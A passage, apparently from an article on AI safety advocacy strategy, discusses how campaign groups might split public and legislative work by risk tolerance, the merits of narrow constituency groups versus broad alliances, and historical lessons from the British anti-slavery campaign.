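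Different groups can also do different work. With B at 10, G at 40 and b at 0.3, a group with an L of 40 can accept an added risk of up to 63%. If L is 200, perhaps because the group holds years of confidential correspondence with officials, the limit is about 8%. So it makes sense for the first group to hold marches and give interviews while the second briefs legislators.

Leicht prefers a different division, among groups that each speak for a particular constituency. Encode, for example, is a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. A narrow group like that is harder for others to take over, and its mistakes are less likely to discredit everyone who works on AI safety. But Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger constituencies.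 Encode's approach may get a particular bill passed, but an international halt would need something closer to the alliance McCoy describes.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes encouragement from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying with growing popular support. Transformer notes that the law against the slave trade came 20 years after the main abolition committee was founded in 1787, and that abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. People who expect superintelligence within a few years would have to make the same combination work much faster.

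Groups that divide the work also have to be actually separate, with their own boards, budgets and decisions, though they can be open about talking to each other. If two groups share a donor and half their volunteers, a reporter will probably treat them as one organisation, and if they have hidden the connection, its discovery will hurt them both.
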